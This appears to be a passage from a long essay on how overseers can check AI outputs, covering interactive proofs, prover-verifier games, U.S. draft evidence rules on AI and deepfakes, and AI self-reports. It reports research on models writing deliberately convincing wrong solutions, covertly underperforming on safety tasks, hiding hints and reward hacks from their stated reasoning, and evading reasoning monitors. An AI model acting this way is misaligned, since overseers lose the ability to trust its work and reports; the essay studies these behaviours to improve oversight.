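A model that was only guessing would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right in all of ten rounds, and about a 1 in a million chance over 20. The overseer can therefore become almost certain that there is a difference it can't hear, without knowing how the model detects it.

Random questions are not always so effective. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a model that says its conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists *J* requirements, such as a speaker not having two sessions at once, and checks one at random. If only one requirement fails, each check has a 1/*J* chance of finding it. With 100 requirements, the organizer would need 299 random checks to reduce the chance of missing the conflict to 5 percent. Checking all 100 in order would take fewer checks and be certain to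 find it.

The agent's 412 tests could have the same weakness. If the new routine fails only on 29 February, about one date in 1,506 exposes the fault, so 412 random dates would miss it 76 percent of the time.

A better check makes a single fault show up almost anywhere. Zhang and colleagues use one that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and suppose a model says that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. If one of the million entries in *C* is wrong, checking a random entry has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Freivalds's method is to choose a random column *r* of zeros and ones, and compare

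> A(Br) with Cr

If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. To see why, suppose an entry in column *j* is wrong. Switching the *j*th number in *r* between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two results in that entry's row, so at most one of the two equally likely values can make the gap zero. Each check needs about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for multiplying the matrices the ordinary way. Twenty checks need about 60 million, and the chance that a wrong *C* passes them all is less than one in a million.

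### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed self-proving models, which learn to convince a verifier of this kind. As Zhang and colleagues describe the method, people write the verifier by hand, and it questions the model about each answer during use. Soundness has to hold against every possible prover, but the model's success in convincing the verifier is only an average over the questions it is likely to get.

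Suppose a model trained to prove its answers gives proofs that the verifier accepts on 90 percent of questions, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer at most once in a million times. The overseer can accept those answers without review and send the rest to a person. An ordinary model that is right 90 percent of the time is much less useful, because the overseer doesn't know which answers to inspect. However, someone has to write the verifier. That is simple for greatest common divisors, but nobody knows how to do it for legal advice or a business plan.

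### When the person checking makes mistakes

The classical theory of interactive proofs assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption, because a tired person may misread even a simple comparison. Let *q* be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong, so its chance of passing is

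> 1 − c·(1 − q)

If *q* is 0.5 and the person is right 95 percent of the time, a false claim passes with a probability of at most 0.525. The person's mistakes hardly weaken the protection against false claims. They do more harm to true claims, because a single mistake can cause a rejection. The table assumes that the model always answers adequately.

| Checks that must all pass | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
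|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 60% |

Longer reviews therefore don't solve every problem. An overseer that rejects too many true claims needs checks that are easier for people to do correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also drop the assumption that rounds are independent. A model may change its strategy after seeing earlier questions, and a person who has made one mistake may be more likely to make another. Their method requires only that the 0.525 limit holds in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

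A bet shows why this is enough. The overseer stakes $1 on the claim. Each passed check multiplies the stake by 1/0.525, and a failed check reduces it to zero. If the claim is false, the stake can't grow on average, so it has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. A higher chance would raise the average above the original $1. An overseer who accepts the claim once the stake reaches $20, which takes five passes here, will therefore accept a false claim at most 5 percent of the time. The overseer can also use some rounds to follow up suspicions, as long as each round keeps a fixed chance of a random check and the formula counts only that chance.

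The same theory can show when several small checks are better than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two matrices in full with doing five Freivalds checks, for the same total effort and a target of at most 5 percent false acceptance. The five small checks would meet the target, at 3.3 percent, but the full multiplication would miss it, at 6.2 percent, because people would make too many mistakes. This result depends on assumed figures for how demanding each task is. If the difficulty were half what the study assumes, the full multiplication would also meet the target, and reviewers using it would accept more true claims than those using the small checks. No people took part in the study, so an overseer would have to measure its own reviewers' error rates before using the formula.

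### Training models to write checkable solutions

For most work, nobody can write a complete verifier by hand. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier instead, using GPT-4-family models and school mathematics problems with known answers. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers still build on the method.

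| Role | Task | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, a small model | Score each solution | Ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones |
| Helpful prover, a large model | Write a solution | Being correct and getting a high score |
| Sneaky prover, the same large model | Write a solution | Being incorrect and getting a high score |

The provers were one model given two different instructions. In each round, the team trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the provers against it. The verifier saw one solution at a time, unlike the judge of a debate, who hears both sides.

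The team also gave people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. For comparison, it trained a model only to get the right answer. That model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible, so the raters became slower and less accurate.

The helpful prover's solutions became easier for the raters to judge over successive rounds. By the end, they were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. Training the prover to write solutions that a small model scored highly had also made them clearer to people, even though the training used no human ratings.

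The clearer model was also less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover got about 60 percent of the problems right, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only on answers. On 1,000 problems, that means about 400 wrong answers instead of 200. If raters catch half the errors in the more accurate model's work, they must catch three-quarters of the errors in the clearer model's work to let the same number through. An overseer should therefore accept the lower accuracy only when clarity greatly improves error detection, or when people must understand the solution for some other reason.

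How well the game works also depends on the verifier's size relative to the prover. Training worked well when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but was unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions stayed hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

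They also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of convincingness, and it worked less well. They attribute this to the helpful and sneaky provers drifting into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without looking at the mathematics. A judge who recognizes a forgery only by its unusual letterhead has the same problem, because the next forger can copy the real letterhead.

### Letting another model write the explanation

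Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another turn its work into a readable proof. They also had a safety reason for using two models, which was that training a model to make its own reasoning look good might teach it to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee tested this approach in February 2026. They first trained a solver to get right answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, and earned rewards only if it kept the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator knew the right answer and learned to argue convincingly for a wrong one. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

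| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. That is encouraging, though the design nearly guarantees it. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, which is the more important question. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. They also acknowledge that their version of the ordinary game gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

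The translator also has to argue for the solver's wrong answers. The solver was wrong on 43 percent of the problems. Kim and Lee note in their mathematical proof that when the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has the same role as the sneaky one, which is to get the verifier to accept a wrong answer. A perfect verifier would reject all these attempts, but with an imperfect one, the overseer might get a clear, well-organized argument for a false conclusion. It would probably be safer to let the translator report that it couldn't find a checkable argument, because that failure would be a warning that the answer may be wrong.

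People already use models as translators in a less formal way. Computational Complexity reports that when OpenAI released a batch of mathematical papers that even experts found hard to read, Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of one on the Unique Games Conjecture and got it.

### Verifiers that can be fooled

Barring bugs, no prover can get a false theorem past Lean's kernel. Trained verifiers offer no such guarantee. In Kirchner and colleagues' first few rounds, the sneaky prover always found wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones. Later verifiers were harder to fool, and those with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood three kinds of attack from the second round until the tests ended. But Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no simple way to test every attack, so these results fall well short of establishing soundness.

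The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler. Early wrong solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while a later one was sound except that it translated a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. Raters caught fewer errors in later rounds, although this comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws. A model that can write such solutions is useful for training and testing reviewers. But it shares its weights with the helpful prover, so a developer who released the helpful prover might also be releasing a model that could deceive people expertly if given a different instruction.

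An overseer should be especially wary of a high score from a verifier that was used to train the model under review, because the model may have learned to exploit that verifier's weaknesses rather than to write good solutions. Scoring the solutions with a second verifier kept out of training, or having people check a random sample, would help to distinguish the two.

### The cost of reviewing AI-assisted mathematics

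Recent mathematics shows how much work remains when a proof is only partly formal. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified, according to Liu. Within days, it had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4 percent of the total, but the share with faults is presumably higher, since readers had barely started. Liu also describes OSVerify, his or her research group's checking system, in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. In each of 11 OpenAI papers, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked.

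Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, gives an unusually detailed account of the work behind one result. AdaBoost is a machine-learning method that repeatedly adjusts how much weight it gives to each training example. Researchers asked in 2012 whether the weights always settle into a repeating cycle, and Wang's counterexample shows that they don't. GPT-5.4 Pro did most of the technical work:

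| Activity | Prompts | Model time |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration and failed attempts | 45 | 18 h 53 min |
| Construction and refinement | 67 | 32 h 41 min |
| Verification | 21 | 12 h 30 min |

The models took about two weeks to produce the construction, and verifying it then took more than a month. Wang blames gaps and ambiguities in the models' explanations, and calls the review extremely tedious. The review was still far less work than finding the counterexample unaided, which nobody had managed in more than a decade.

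Wang supplies a certificate for part of the proof. One program confirms 16 finite facts with exact arithmetic, and a second, based on different software, rechecks the main inequalities. Both programs follow the same mathematical specification, so a mistake in it would affect both. Wang lists each of the 16 facts beside the proof step that uses it, so readers can look for such a mistake by comparing them one at a time, much as Szeider compared OpenAI's formal statement with its English claim.

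It may also help to simplify a proof before people review it. Newer models reduced Wang's counterexample from 10³⁰ training examples to 2,500 and halved the number of regions to check in the proof. Within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, two researchers posted simpler proofs by giving up the best possible bound on speed. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an even simpler proof. An overseer with a correct but nearly unreadable proof could ask a model for a shorter or weaker version that still supports the claim, and give the experts that version to review.

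## When the evidence is a machine's own judgement

The coding agent's last sentence, "I found no other problems," rests only on the agent's judgement, which is only as reliable as the agent's skill at finding faults. Courts have a similar difficulty when a party offers a machine's conclusion, such as a facial recognition match, and no witness can explain how the machine reached it.

### An accuracy test inside an authenticity rule

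Rule 901(b)(9), the example about processes that give accurate results, is the existing federal rule closest to this problem. Professor Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* explains his objection that the other examples in Rule 901(b) help to identify one particular letter, recording or image, while this one concerns a system that can produce any number of them.

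His objection matters because authentication has the lower standard of proof. A party relying on a human expert must persuade the judge that the expert's methods are probably reliable. A party with a doubtful machine would much rather meet the authentication standard than have to show the same about the machine.

Professor Daniel Capra, the reporter who drafts rules for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, agreed that the provision mixes up authenticity and reliability. He still advised against repealing it, because courts might need it for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines.

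The essay, published by the Texas Law Review, tested that worry by collecting federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule, and found only 19. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in just two of them. More often, the judge mentioned it as a suitable method, or the opponent complained that the other side should have used it. Nearly all the cases concerned computers, phones, GPS units and similar electronics, and none involved scales or blood pressure machines. Thirteen of the 19 opinions also mentioned the ordinary alternative, a witness who knows the item.

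Judges rarely write opinions about undisputed evidence, so the sample can't show how often lawyers rely on the rule, but it does show the confusion that Imwinkelried describes. In *United States v. Gogic*, the government offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages that had allegedly been decrypted and organized with AI. The judge declined to admit them all in advance, partly because the government's certificate did nothing to establish the "origins or reliability" of the information. Evidence of the information's origin would not have shown that it was reliable. In *United States v. Gafford*, by contrast, an appeals court accepted testimony from a woman who had tracked missing mail with an Apple AirTag and did not know how the device worked inside.

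The essay concludes that Rule 901(b)(9) should probably stay for now, because it is sometimes the only check on the accuracy of data that a lay witness presents. That seems right for courts, but an overseer has no reason to copy the arrangement and should ask separately whether the agent wrote a sentence and whether the agent is good at the task the sentence describes.

### Draft Rule 707

Rule 702 requires a party who calls an expert to persuade the judge that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on enough facts or data, that the expert's methods are reliable, and that the expert applied them reliably to the case. The rule covers any AI tool the expert relied on, but it does not clearly cover an AI conclusion presented without an expert. According to Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin, whose summary of the gap appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026),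 no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant committed the crime.

The committee drafted Rule 707 to close the gap. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, it voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The two-sentence text published in August applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

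The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) mentions more than 70 written comments and two hearings. The minutes of the May 2026 meeting record 59 comments received by the deadline, of which 3 supported the draft as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and the committee's May 2026 redraft covers only products of "artificial intelligence". It also drops the exemption for simple instruments, requires reasonable notice to the other side, and exempts facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof, such as a driving distance from Google Maps.

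The hardest question was whether other proof could replace an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered three versions. One always required an expert to satisfy the judge that the system was reliable. Another also required an expert at trial, where the opponent could cross-examine them. The committee preferred a middle version, in which the party must ordinarily provide an expert but the judge may accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". The explanatory note gives two examples of such proof, convincing validation tests and objective studies with a low error rate.

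The committee held off sending the redraft out for comment so that it could first hear from technologists and trial lawyers at a mini-conference. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) gives the date as 15 October 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the conference's purpose as evaluating whether Rule 707 and the companion draft on deepfakes are necessary.

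The project now looks likely to stall. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it, amid worries about burdens on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI. Bellin's abstract already describes the published draft as one that did not survive public comment. The rule could not take effect before December 2029, even if the committee revives it.

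### Is a special rule needed?

The Department of Justice said the problem of AI output offered without an expert had yet to appear in court. It argued that judges can already require an expert under their general power to manage how parties present evidence. It also feared that the definition of AI would cover familiar tools that combine AI with other technology.

Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She gave the example of Cellebrite, which copies data from phones. A plain copy may not need an expert, but if someone then feeds it into an AI tool that infers who was working with whom, the inference should get the same scrutiny as a human analyst's opinion. Professor Andrea Roth added that a judge can now admit such an inference through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

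Both sides may be right about the present law, because judges can demand an expert but don't have to. A defendant's protection therefore depends on which judge hears the case, which is a good argument for a rule. Nobody has established how common the problem is. Owens cited particular cases but gave no count, and *Gogic* was the only one of the Texas Law Review's 19 opinions in which anyone had used AI to create the evidence.

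Other critics shared the committee's aim but disliked its text. Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that the August version would let in more unreliable testimony. Some commenters feared that it would let parties introduce AI conclusions without calling a witness. The redraft largely meets this objection by normally requiring an expert. A witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) thought that machines needed their own standards because Rule 702 is worded for human experts. Capra replied that parties often present AI output through an expert, so separate standards would subject the same testimony to two different tests.

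The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* gives the simplest argument for the rule, which is that parties shouldn't be able to avoid the safeguards on human experts by using a machine instead. Few managers would accept "I found no other problems" from an unknown contractor without asking about the contractor's record, and someone overseeing a model has the same reason to ask about its record when it makes that claim.

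### Putting the committee's questions to an agent

The note to the redraft lists factors for a judge to consider. They concern trials, so applying them to an agent's report is an interpretation, but most of them transfer well.

| Question in the note | What the overseer needs to know about "I found no other problems" |
|---|---|
| Are the inputs good enough for a valid result? | Whether the agent read all the changed code, and the code that depends on it |
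| Has anyone validated the process in similar conditions? | How often this version of the model finds known faults in programs like this one |
| What records does the system keep, and can anyone reproduce the output? | Whether the trace shows the search, and whether a fresh run reaches the same verdict |
| Have outsiders evaluated it, and does the opponent have access? | Whether someone other than the developer measured the error rate, and whether a sceptical reviewer can run the model |
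| Does the opponent know enough about how and why it works? | What the agent looked for, and what it would have counted as a problem |

The note also states that a certification under Rule 902(13), which vouches only for origin, is not enough for output of this kind.

Language models are weakest on explanation. The note advises judges to reject, in most cases, the output of a process that nobody can explain. It makes an exception if an expert can describe how the machine was trained and validation studies show that it rarely makes mistakes. This exception is reasonable. An explanation is useful mainly because it helps people predict when a method will fail, and a good record on similar cases can partly serve that purpose, though it covers only the cases somebody tried.

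The committee worried that jurors could not see AI output cross-examined even after a court admitted it, and in its note it suggested warning them that a machine can be wrong. An opponent might still show that the machine had earlier given inconsistent results. An overseer can check for such inconsistency by running the model ten times on the same program, starting afresh each time. If three runs report a fault and seven report none, the model's original claim deserves little trust. Ten matching answers are less reassuring than they look, because every run has the same blind spots.

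### What a validated error rate would tell the overseer

Someone could validate the agent's judgement by giving it programs whose faults are already known and counting how many it finds. Suppose that 30 percent of its finished programs still contain a fault, and that it reports a problem in 80 percent of those and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 programs, it passes 60 of the 300 faulty ones and 630 of the 700 sound ones. Its report of "no other problems" is therefore wrong in 60 of 690 cases, or 8.7 percent.

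The table shows what happens to that figure when one thing changes. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Reports of no problems | Wrong reports | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 690 | 60 | 8.7% |
| Harder work, with faults in 60% of programs | 480 | 120 | 25.0% |
| The agent finds only 40% of the faulty programs | 810 | 180 | 22.2% |
| The agent never looks | 1,000 | 300 | 30.0% |

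An agent that never inspects the programs produces the most reassuring reports, but they carry no information, because 30 percent of the programs were already faulty.

The measurement is also uncertain. If the agent finds 80 of 100 planted faults, its true rate could plausibly be between about 71 and 87 percent, which puts the share of wrong reports between roughly 6 and 12 percent. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because they include only faults that someone thought of.

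### When the rate stops applying

The second row of the table shows why a rate measured on one task may not hold for another. The agent is as good at finding faults as before, but more of the programs have them, so its clean reports are wrong almost three times as often. In practice its skill would probably fall too. A model that reliably spots errors in date handling may be poor at spotting when two processes interfere with each other. In its note, the committee similarly asks whether training data represent the population involved in the case.

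A new version of the model needs a new measurement. An overseer can quickly retest it on the same set of known faults, but this works only if the set has stayed private. If the developer has trained on the set, the new version may recognize the answers without being any better at finding other faults.

Incentives are harder to test for. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that one of the company's models did worse work on some tasks without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. A model may therefore not apply its measured skill to a given job. A rate measured on ordinary tasks would have overstated the quality of the affected work, and the model's own reports would not have corrected the error. Human experts can hold back too, but a court can at least ask who is paying them and what they stand to gain.

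An overseer can look for such differences by giving the model jobs that contain known faults and differ only in their stated purpose. If the detection rate drops for one purpose, the overall rate is not a reliable guide for that kind of work. The test jobs must look like real ones, or the model may work harder on the tests. Mixing known faults into everyday work is therefore better than running a separate test, as long as someone removes the faults afterwards.

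### Training models to report their own faults

If a model has information about a fault, the simplest way to find the fault would be to ask the model. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit factual mistakes in simple question-and-answer exercises. They then gave the models a hidden goal to pursue alongside an ordinary task and questioned them about it. Questioning detected the goal with an F1 of 0.98 in the trained models and zero in the untrained model, which lied. It is encouraging that training on small errors carried over to something so different. But the hidden goal was in the model's instructions, so this result doesn't show that questioning would reveal a bug the agent did not detect.

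OpenAI tried a more general method in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). After answering, the model writes a separate "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. The confession is rewarded only for honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it disobeyed. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4 percent of cases.

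That figure is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have concealed 22 percent of its misbehaviour. This would still be a large improvement on no confession at all, and a confession takes seconds to produce, but an overseer who assumed that the model had behaved well whenever it didn't confess would miss that 22 percent.

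### Whether stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the explanation that the committee wants from an expert. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning explains the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

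They also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Both models are now old, and newer ones may disclose more or less. An overseer can still use the method by planting hints in its own tasks and measuring how often the model it uses mentions them.

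If a model's stated reasoning includes no improper shortcut, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't use one. Suppose that half of a model's answers depend on such a shortcut, and that the shortcut appears in the reasoning for a quarter of those answers and never for the others. An answer whose reasoning includes no shortcut still has a 43 percent chance of depending on one.

A model's stated reasoning is sometimes very informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught much more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. But when they penalized the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. A developer who wants the reasoning to stay useful as evidence should therefore be very cautious about training on it.

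The kind of task also matters. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model can easily leave a simple influence, such as a hint, out of its account, but has more trouble hiding steps it must write down to solve the problem. On this view, the agent's reasoning is fairly good evidence of how it worked through a long calculation, but poor evidence of why it decided to stop looking for faults.

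### Is a self-report evidence or only a lead?

A model's report on its own work can meet the law's test of relevance, because it can change the probability of a fault. In the example above, a clean report lowers the chance of a remaining fault from 30 to 8.7 percent, and a report of a problem raises it to 77 percent, because 240 of the agent's 310 alarms are genuine. A cautious overseer who treated such reports only as leads to check, and never as evidence, would be stricter than that test requires.

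Those figures depend on measured rates, and an overseer who has not measured them can't distinguish this agent from the one that never looks. For that overseer, the cautious view of clean reports is correct, and an unvalidated "I found no other problems" should not change their estimate.

Admissions are different, because they are useful even without validation. If the agent reports that its routine fails on 29 February, the overseer can check by running that date. The law also tends to treat statements against the speaker's own interests as more reliable. Under Rule 804(b)(3), a hearsay exception for witnesses who are unavailable, a court may admit a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. This reasoning applies poorly to a model that is rewarded for confessing, because the model loses nothing by admitting a fault and may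 invent faults if the rewards are badly designed.

Validated reports can save work, but only if their error rate is low enough for the stakes. Suppose an independent search for faults takes 30 minutes and always succeeds, while a missed fault wastes ten hours. The search is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 5 percent. That chance is still above 5 percent after a clean report from the agent that finds 80 percent of faulty programs, so the overseer should search anyway. If the numbers of faults and false alarms stayed the same, the agent would have to find about 89 percent of faulty programs before the overseer could skip the search.

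The overseer can also ask the agent to state what it checked. "I read the four files that call this routine, ran it on the last day of every month from 1900 to 2100, and found no failures" contains several claims that the trace can confirm or refute. The reviewer still has to rely on the agent's judgement for anything it did not think to try, but a reviewer who notices that time zones are missing from the list can start by checking those.

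## Who must prove what when a claim is challenged

A reviewer who notices that the coding agent never checked time zones has reason to suspect other problems. The overseer must then decide whether this justifies a full inquiry, and whether the reviewer or the agent should conduct it.

Lawyers divide the duty to prove a fact into two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence to make a fact worth deciding, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides it. A presumption is a rule that a court must accept a fact until someone offers evidence against it. Under Federal Rule 301, a presumption in a civil case normally moves the burden of production, but not the burden of persuasion, to the opponent.

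### When silence is a good sign

Accepting claims by default saves work because most claims are sound and nobody disputes them. It is safe only if somebody would object to the bad ones. That person needs a motive to object, access to the evidence and enough skill to recognize a fault. The share of wrong claims that draw a challenge is then

> c = m · a · s

Here *m* is the chance that someone has a motive to object, *a* is the chance that this person can access the evidence, and *s* is the chance that they then spot the fault. Suppose 5 percent of claims are wrong and nobody challenges a correct one. If all three chances are 0.9, challengers catch 73 percent of the wrong claims, and only 1.4 percent of the unchallenged claims are wrong. If *a* drops to 0.1, the share of unchallenged claims that are wrong rises to 4.6 percent, so the overseer learns almost nothing from the lack of a challenge.

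Some hearings have no challenger, because judges often grant emergency orders before hearing from the other side. A memo in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' agenda book quotes Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, who imagined his wife cloning his voice to create a threatening message and using it to get a restraining order. Nobody in the room would have a reason to question the recording, and he thought a judge would sign the order every time.

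A fake can also do harm before anyone exposes it. One federal judge told the committee's researchers about an informant who gave the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the details came out only when a court sentenced the informant. The original case file contains no ruling on authenticity, so a researcher counting disputes over fakes would have missed the case.

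### Draft Rule 901(c), step by step

Draft Rule 901(c) mainly addresses the risks that parties will call genuine exhibits fake and that the low bar for authentication will let fakes through. It applies when a party says that generative AI fabricated all or part of an exhibit, including one that would otherwise be self-authenticating under Rule 902.

1. The challenger gives the other parties reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise.
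2. The challenger offers evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". A bare allegation is not enough, and without such evidence the court makes no inquiry.
3. If the challenger succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic.
4. If the proponent fails, the judge excludes the exhibit. Otherwise the jury can see it, and the challenger can still argue that it is fake.

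A summary in the May 2026 report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules assigns step 3 to the opponent. This is evidently a slip, because the rule's text and explanatory note both assign it to the proponent.

Under the present rule, the jury can see an exhibit that the judge thinks is probably fake if a reasonable juror might accept it as genuine. The draft would require the judge to exclude that exhibit once the challenger had produced evidence of fabrication.

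The usual kinds of proof would often fall short at step 3. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal court in Virginia held a hearing on a recorded phone call that the defendant called a deepfake, and found the recording authentic because a witness knew the defendant's voice. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, rightly objects that a good fake would fool such a witness. An overseer has the same problem when a second check depends on the same weak signal as the first.

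### Baseless claims of fakery

As people learn about deepfakes, liars can more easily dismiss genuine recordings, an advantage legal writers call the "liar's dividend". The draft's note relies on existing rules to limit this advantage, and its main example is *United States v. Peterson* (2019). The defence wanted to show the jury how easily someone can fake a text message. The Fourth Circuit upheld the trial judge's refusal under Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence when the risk of prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. The demonstration would have cast doubt on all screenshots of text messages, and the defence had not tried to connect it to the screenshots in the case.

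The note also cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a federal court in New York undid a judgment for the defence because the defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the council similarly advises judges to decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting it just because the technology exists nor dismissing it without consideration.

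In *State v. Amyda*, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothes and a tattoo on the defendant's hand. The police never found the device that made the video. Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The defence had pointed to publicity about deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had altered this video.

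The New York Court of Appeals gave similar matching details little weight in *Matter of M.S.*, where someone with technical skills had held the videos. Judge Singas, dissenting, objected that parties offering a video would now have to disprove even a baseless claim of fakery, and cited draft Rule 901(c) as a better approach. The draft would at least make courts ask the same question, but a challenger might still have trouble answering it when nobody can find the original device.

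Courts can also spend a lot of effort on weak challenges. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a casino claimed that someone had inserted speech into security footage, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the picture. The court rejected the claim after reading a sworn statement from the police, studying an expert's report and watching the footage. But the jolt gave him more than a bare allegation, so the draft's first hurdle might not have spared the court all this work.

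### The survey and the decision to wait

The committee has held the draft back mainly because courts have seen few disputes over deepfakes. In the Federal Judicial Center's survey, 15 judges reported such a dispute, and 10 of them had seen only one. The survey had a 45 percent response rate, and researchers could trace only four of the disputes. One of those four concerned a zoomed-in clip, which people wouldn't normally call a deepfake.

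Among judges who had never seen a deepfake dispute, 55 percent wanted to amend the rules, compared with only 5 of the 15 who had seen one. Fifteen judges are too few to settle the matter, but their answers are some evidence that judges can handle these disputes under the present rules.

Judges agreed less on how to handle a challenge. Of the judges who had never handled such a dispute, 82 percent said they would require the challenger to make some initial showing. Of those who described that showing, 42 percent wanted at least minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and 35 percent would accept a reasoned argument. Judges who had handled real disputes were evenly split on whether they had required any showing. A rule would make their practice more consistent, which is a better reason to adopt one than the number of deepfakes so far.

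Capra also argued that rulemaking is slow. If the committee had published the draft in 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028, and a year of public comment would have shown whether the problem was growing. The committee chose instead to discuss the draft alongside Rule 707 at an October 2026 conference. It wanted advice on whether the rule should cover all AI or only generative AI, and whether courts need it now, later or not at all.

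The conference does not seem to have moved the draft forward. The next day, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could cause problems for courts. But Law360 has since described officials as close to shelving the committee's AI project. The draft has not gone out for public comment, and a year's delay pushes its earliest possible date to December 2029.

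### A default that failed: Horizon

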